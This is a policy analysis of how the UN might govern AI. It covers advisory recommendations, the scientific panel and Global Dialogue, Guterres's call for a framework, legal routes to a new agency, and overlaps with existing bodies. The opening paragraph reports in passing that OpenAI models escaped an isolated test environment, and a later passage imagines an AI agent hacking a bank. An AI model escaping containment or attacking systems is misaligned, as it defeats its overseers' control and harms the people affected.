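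The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The first condition requires only a prospect, and OpenAI's models have already escaped an isolated test environment, so a government could reasonably argue that an agency is already justified. But the advisory body assigned nobody to decide when a condition had been met, and left any formal step to member states. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear, which is a good argument against relying on such conditions at all.

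The advisory body suggested that an agency, if governments wanted one, could write safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that countries meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. These functions are close to the AI Safety Agency's mandate, except that they do not include the ban. None of them resembles the IT Security Agency's certification work.

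### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 governments turned two of the seven recommendations into UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that governs both, limits them to non-military AI.

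The panel has 40 members, with at most two from any country or employer. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write a summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs. Their task is to analyse existing research, and they have no right to demand a company's data or test a model. If a laboratory keeps a dangerous result to itself, the panel will probably not know about it.

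The Dialogue is a discussion forum that meets once a year for up to two days, after which its two co-chairs write a summary. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year and voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents, but the resolution provides for only one meeting and contains nothing about incidents. Neither body has its own budget. The UN supports them from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may donate if they do so publicly. That is acceptable for a discussion forum, but a regulator could not safely depend on donations from the companies it regulated.

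The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States later objected to the panel. According to the Inquirer, an American representative said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection as opaque. Guterres said that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. The panel can only write reports, so it would not take any authority from the United States. The United States would presumably object much more to an agency that could ban a model. The Korea Times (2026) reported a similar American warning against centralised control at a summit in New Delhi in February.

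The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty, and the format would hardly have allowed it. If each delegation had spoken for just five minutes, the speeches would have taken

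163 × 5 = 815 minutes, or more than 13 hours

The panel's preliminary report, presented in Geneva, warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel had already warned in June of a catastrophe caused either by malicious people or by the technology itself. This warning is much stronger than the advisory body's report, which had concentrated on near-term risks, and it makes it easier to argue for an agency. But the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it cannot recommend creating an agency.

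The meeting's main achievement was its broad attendance. In 2024 the advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The institutes' network has ten members and the September statement has about 20 national signatories, so the UN is still the only place where most countries can take part in discussions on AI.

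### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked UN members "to develop within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). However, the UN's own news report, reproduced in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), says he asked them to "begin discussions" on one. He seems to have made both requests, but the second is weaker because a government could satisfy it by attending a meeting.

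The framework Guterres proposed would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would get help to put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which the 2025 resolution had left out. A day later, he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

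Guterres did not say who would carry out the oversight. It could be independent whether it was done by experts who read governments' reports or by inspectors with access to models and data centres. The experts would have advisory powers, while the inspectors would need a treaty or the consent of each host country.

Guterres's call has no legal force. A Secretary-General can propose, persuade and convene, and can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council under Article 99 of the UN Charter, but cannot oblige a government to negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor, whom governments had not chosen when he spoke, will hold office for almost all of the year Guterres set.

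The UN calendar gives that successor a chance. The second Dialogue will be in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly can also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Diplomats could use these consultations to draft a framework close to Guterres's deadline, although the existing process would not cover military AI.

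Asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said it had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados could write that into its own law or contracts without an international agency, but the switch would stop only people in Barbados from using the model. Mottley also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. An agent running on a foreign server could do that even after Barbados had cut off access, and her government would need help from the country where the agent was running to stop it.

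### Four legal routes

States could give a new AI body one of four legal forms. The Security Council's permanent members could not veto its creation in any of these forms, because they have no veto in the General Assembly or in a treaty conference. They could use their veto if the body later needed the Council to punish a country.

| Route | Who must consent | Who pays | Does the veto matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
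| Specialised agency | States that ratify its treaty, then a UN council and the General Assembly | Its members | Only if it needs the Council to enforce a decision |
| Autonomous organisation tied to the UN | States that ratify its treaty, then its own members and the General Assembly | Its members | Yes, when it refers a breach to the Council |
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | A majority of the Assembly, or two-thirds on important questions | All UN members, or voluntary donors | Hardly, since it would have no binding decisions to enforce |
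| Body outside the UN | Its founding states | Its members | Only for the use of force or UN sanctions |

Article 57 of the UN Charter covers specialised agencies, which states create by treaty to work in economic, social, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the 54-member Economic and Social Council makes an agreement with each organisation, and the General Assembly approves it. The World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are examples. The UN can make recommendations to specialised agencies, but they have their own members, budgets and governing bodies.

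Turning a UN body into a specialised agency can take a long time. The UN Industrial Development Organization began in 1966 as an organ of the General Assembly. Governments adopted a constitution to make it a specialised agency in 1979, but it took until 1985 for enough of them to ratify it. The United States left in 1996 and stopped contributing funds.

The IAEA is not a UN specialised agency, because its work concerns peace and security as well as energy, so its founders wanted it to deal directly with the General Assembly and the Security Council. Its 1957 relationship agreement with the UN recognises it as autonomous. The agency reports to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when appropriate, and gives the Council information and assistance on request. The Assembly can comment on the administrative side of the agency's budget but does not set it.

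The agreement gives the IAEA a regular way to bring a breach before the Security Council, but does not oblige the Council to act. The Council can impose sanctions or inspections that bind every country, and after the 1991 Gulf War it sent its own weapons inspectors into Iraq. It could not do the same to the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, because either could veto the decision.

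The IAEA's statute also suggests how an AI treaty could bring in the countries that matter most. The statute required 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from a list of five nuclear powers and suppliers: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by some of the countries with frontier developers. Requiring all of them would be riskier. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect.

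Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create the subsidiary organs it needs for its work, as it did with the children's agency UNICEF. This is the fastest route because it takes only one resolution and needs no ratification by parliaments. But the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to governments, and it cannot give an organ powers over them that it lacks itself, so the organ's inspectors could enter a data centre only with the host country's permission.

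Its budget would also be vulnerable. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%, so an organ that antagonized both could lose over two-fifths of its income if they withheld their payments. Voluntary contributions would avoid a dispute over the regular budget but could stop at any time.

States can also set up a body outside the UN without its approval, either by signing a treaty or by simply agreeing to cooperate. The Financial Action Task Force and China's new AI organisation, WAICO, work this way, as OpenAI's forum presumably would. The founders choose the members and rules, which makes such a body easier to start, but countries left out have less reason to accept the results. It would still normally need the Security Council's approval to use force.

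### Where the Harnessing AI Risk plan fits

Under the Trustless Computing Association's plan, the first states would form a caucus in the UN General Assembly but write the treaty outside the UN, in their own constituent assembly. They would later bring the organisation into the UN system with its own governance.

A caucus has no legal powers. Its members agree on a position and vote together. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the 50 states that the association wants to gather before its constituent assembly would have 26% of the 193 votes. If every country voted, those 50 would need 47 more votes for a simple majority and 79 more for two-thirds.

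Campaigners for the abolition of nuclear weapons have already tried something similar. In 2016 a group of mostly smaller states persuaded the General Assembly to call a conference on banning nuclear weapons, although four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted against it. The conference adopted a treaty the next year by 122 votes to one, and it took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed country has joined. The precedent supports the association's claim that smaller states can produce a treaty without the great powers, but it also shows that such a treaty may do little to bind the great powers.

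The plan's unusual voting rules would be less of an obstacle. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are both specialised agencies, and both give wealthier members more votes. The International Labour Organization gives each country four delegates, two from its government and one each from employers and workers. The employer and worker delegates do not answer to their government and can vote against it, although directly elected citizens would still be new.

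The Lab would cause more trouble. The closest precedent is the International Seabed Authority, an autonomous organisation that regulates deep-sea mining. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention also gave it a commercial arm, the Enterprise, to do some of the mining. The United States and other industrial countries objected, partly because the Enterprise would compete with their companies on favourable terms. Governments weakened the Enterprise in 1994 to meet these objections, but the United States still did not ratify the convention, and the Enterprise has never mined anything. American AI companies would have similar complaints about an organisation that ran a laboratory and could ban their models.

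The autonomous organisation suits the plan best of the four forms. A ban on dangerous AI is a matter of international security, and an agreement like the IAEA's would let the AI Safety Agency report breaches directly to the Security Council. States could draft the treaty without a veto, as the association wants, but the Council's permanent members could veto any sanctions the agency sought.

### Overlaps with the AI Safety Agency

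The scientific panel would be the easiest UN body for the agency to work with. The panel could assess the evidence on risks while the agency decided what to do about them. This division would also make it harder to accuse the agency of choosing evidence to suit its decisions. The agency would have to do its own testing, since the panel only reviews research.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, would overlap with the proposed agency on standards. Its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which covers human rights, transparency and human oversight, among other subjects. UNESCO also helps governments assess whether they are ready to manage AI. The recommendation is not binding and sets no technical limits on frontier models, so the two sets of standards could coexist if the new agency kept to catastrophic risks. The United States is due to leave UNESCO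 at the end of December 2026, so American companies would be unlikely to follow rules made there.

The ITU, which coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications, also writes technical standards for AI. The advisory body counted 117 AI standards that the ITU and the other main standards organisations had published by mid-2024, but these organisations had no agreed definition of "safety". If the AI Safety Agency wrote another standard with its own definition, it would add to the confusion. It could instead set the acceptable level of risk and ask the existing organisations to work out how to measure it.

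The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital envoy jointly run the Dialogue's secretariat. Any rivalry over a new agency would begin among their officials. All three would have reason to worry that the agency might take over some of their work, and governments would ask them for advice on whether to create it.

### Overlaps with the IT Security Agency

The ITU's work on security is older than its work on AI. One of its standards, X.509, sets the format of the digital certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. The IT Security Agency would need similar certificates to show that a firmware update for a control subsystem came from the right source, and it could use the existing format. The ITU does not monitor chip production or test products by trying to break into them, so most of the agency's certification work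 would not duplicate the ITU's.

In July 2025, governments agreed to set up a permanent UN mechanism for discussing their own conduct in cyberspace. It builds on 11 voluntary norms from 2015. Under one, countries should protect supply chains and prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology, and under another, they should encourage responsible reporting of security flaws. The Trustless Computing Association's rules on witnessed chip-making and the disclosure of flaws have the same aims. However, the UN mechanism works by consensus and has no inspectors. A government suspected of sabotaging chips could therefore block any finding against it, but the agency could still refuse to certify the chips.

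The mechanism also has a directory of officials whom governments can contact after a cyber incident. States could use the directory for AI incidents as well, without waiting for either agency.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would be harder to reconcile with the plan. About 70 governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Members must make intentional computer break-ins a crime and help each other obtain electronic evidence of serious crimes. The duty to help with evidence overlaps with the role of the Judicial Board, which would decide foreign requests for data under the association's rules.

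The convention could conflict with the association's rules. For example, if Brazil and Switzerland had both ratified the convention, a Brazilian prosecutor might request a suspect's messages from a certified server room in Geneva. Under the convention, the Swiss authorities would consider the request under Swiss law and could refuse it on certain grounds, but the association's rules would leave the decision to the Judicial Board. If the Swiss authorities approved the request and the board refused it, the provider would have to break either Swiss law or the conditions of its certificate. The founding treaty could prevent this by making the board's decisions binding on the authorities of member states, but few governments would let an outside board make the final decision on criminal evidence in their own territory.

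### Adapting existing agencies

Some critics of a new agency would rather give existing agencies more to do. Ryan Nabil, who directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, made this case to the UN's technology envoy in September 2023. His accompanying paper, *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil, 2023), argues that AI causes very different problems in different fields, such as autonomous weapons in arms control, surveillance in human rights, and poor countries' access to AI in development. It argues that one agency would be unlikely to handle all of these well, whereas specialised UN bodies already have experts in each field.

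Nabil also thinks that countries disagree too much for a general agency to work. The UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed easily in late 2023, but five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it and eight, including China, Israel and Turkey, abstained, even though it was not binding. Those withholding support included several of the countries with the most advanced weapons. He expects even less agreement on long-term AI risks, because scientists dispute them, and recommends voluntary frameworks, technical standards and help for developing countries.

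The American government made a similar argument under President Biden. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) quotes a confidential paper that called new UN mechanisms "premature" until governments understood what existing agencies could not do. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, also wanted the UN to concentrate on access and training and leave the rest to more flexible networks. Opposition to a new UN agency therefore predates the second Trump administration, and a change of president might not end it.

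Nabil's argument is strongest against an agency "without a specific mandate". That description fits the IT Security Agency, which would handle a mix of diplomatic phones, AI controls and social media, better than it fits the AI Safety Agency. His three examples also leave out the main problem that the AI Safety Agency would address. No existing UN body is responsible for finding out whether a company has trained a model that its own staff cannot control.

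UNESCO, the ITU, ICAO and the IAEA also lack the power to enter an AI developer's data centre, demand a model or order a company to stop training. UNESCO can ask governments to report on their AI policies. The ITU can publish a test method, but it cannot make a company use it. ICAO audits governments' oversight of aviation, and the IAEA's inspectors may examine only what states have agreed to under nuclear treaties.

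Adapting an existing agency could in principle give it such powers. The International Maritime Organization began voluntary audits of its members' oversight of shipping in 2006 and made them compulsory in 2016. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA wrote an additional protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places. These examples support Nabil's preference for building on existing agencies, but the maritime audits took ten years to become compulsory, and the IAEA's protocol applies only to countries that accept it. To let the ITU inspect AI developers, governments would have to amend its constitution, which they normally do only at a conference held every four years, and then ratify the change. That would be about as hard as negotiating a new treaty, and the ITU would still have to hire most of the specialists it needed.

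The Carnegie Endowment expects governments to adapt existing institutions more often than they create new ones, but accepts that some tasks may need a new body. The clearest candidate is inspection of frontier developers. Much of the other work could start sooner. When the General Assembly reviews the panel's terms, it could let the panel collect incident reports and test models that companies offer voluntarily, and the ITU could publish common formats for both. These changes would need no treaty and would give governments better evidence than the advisory body had in 2024 on whether voluntary access is enough.
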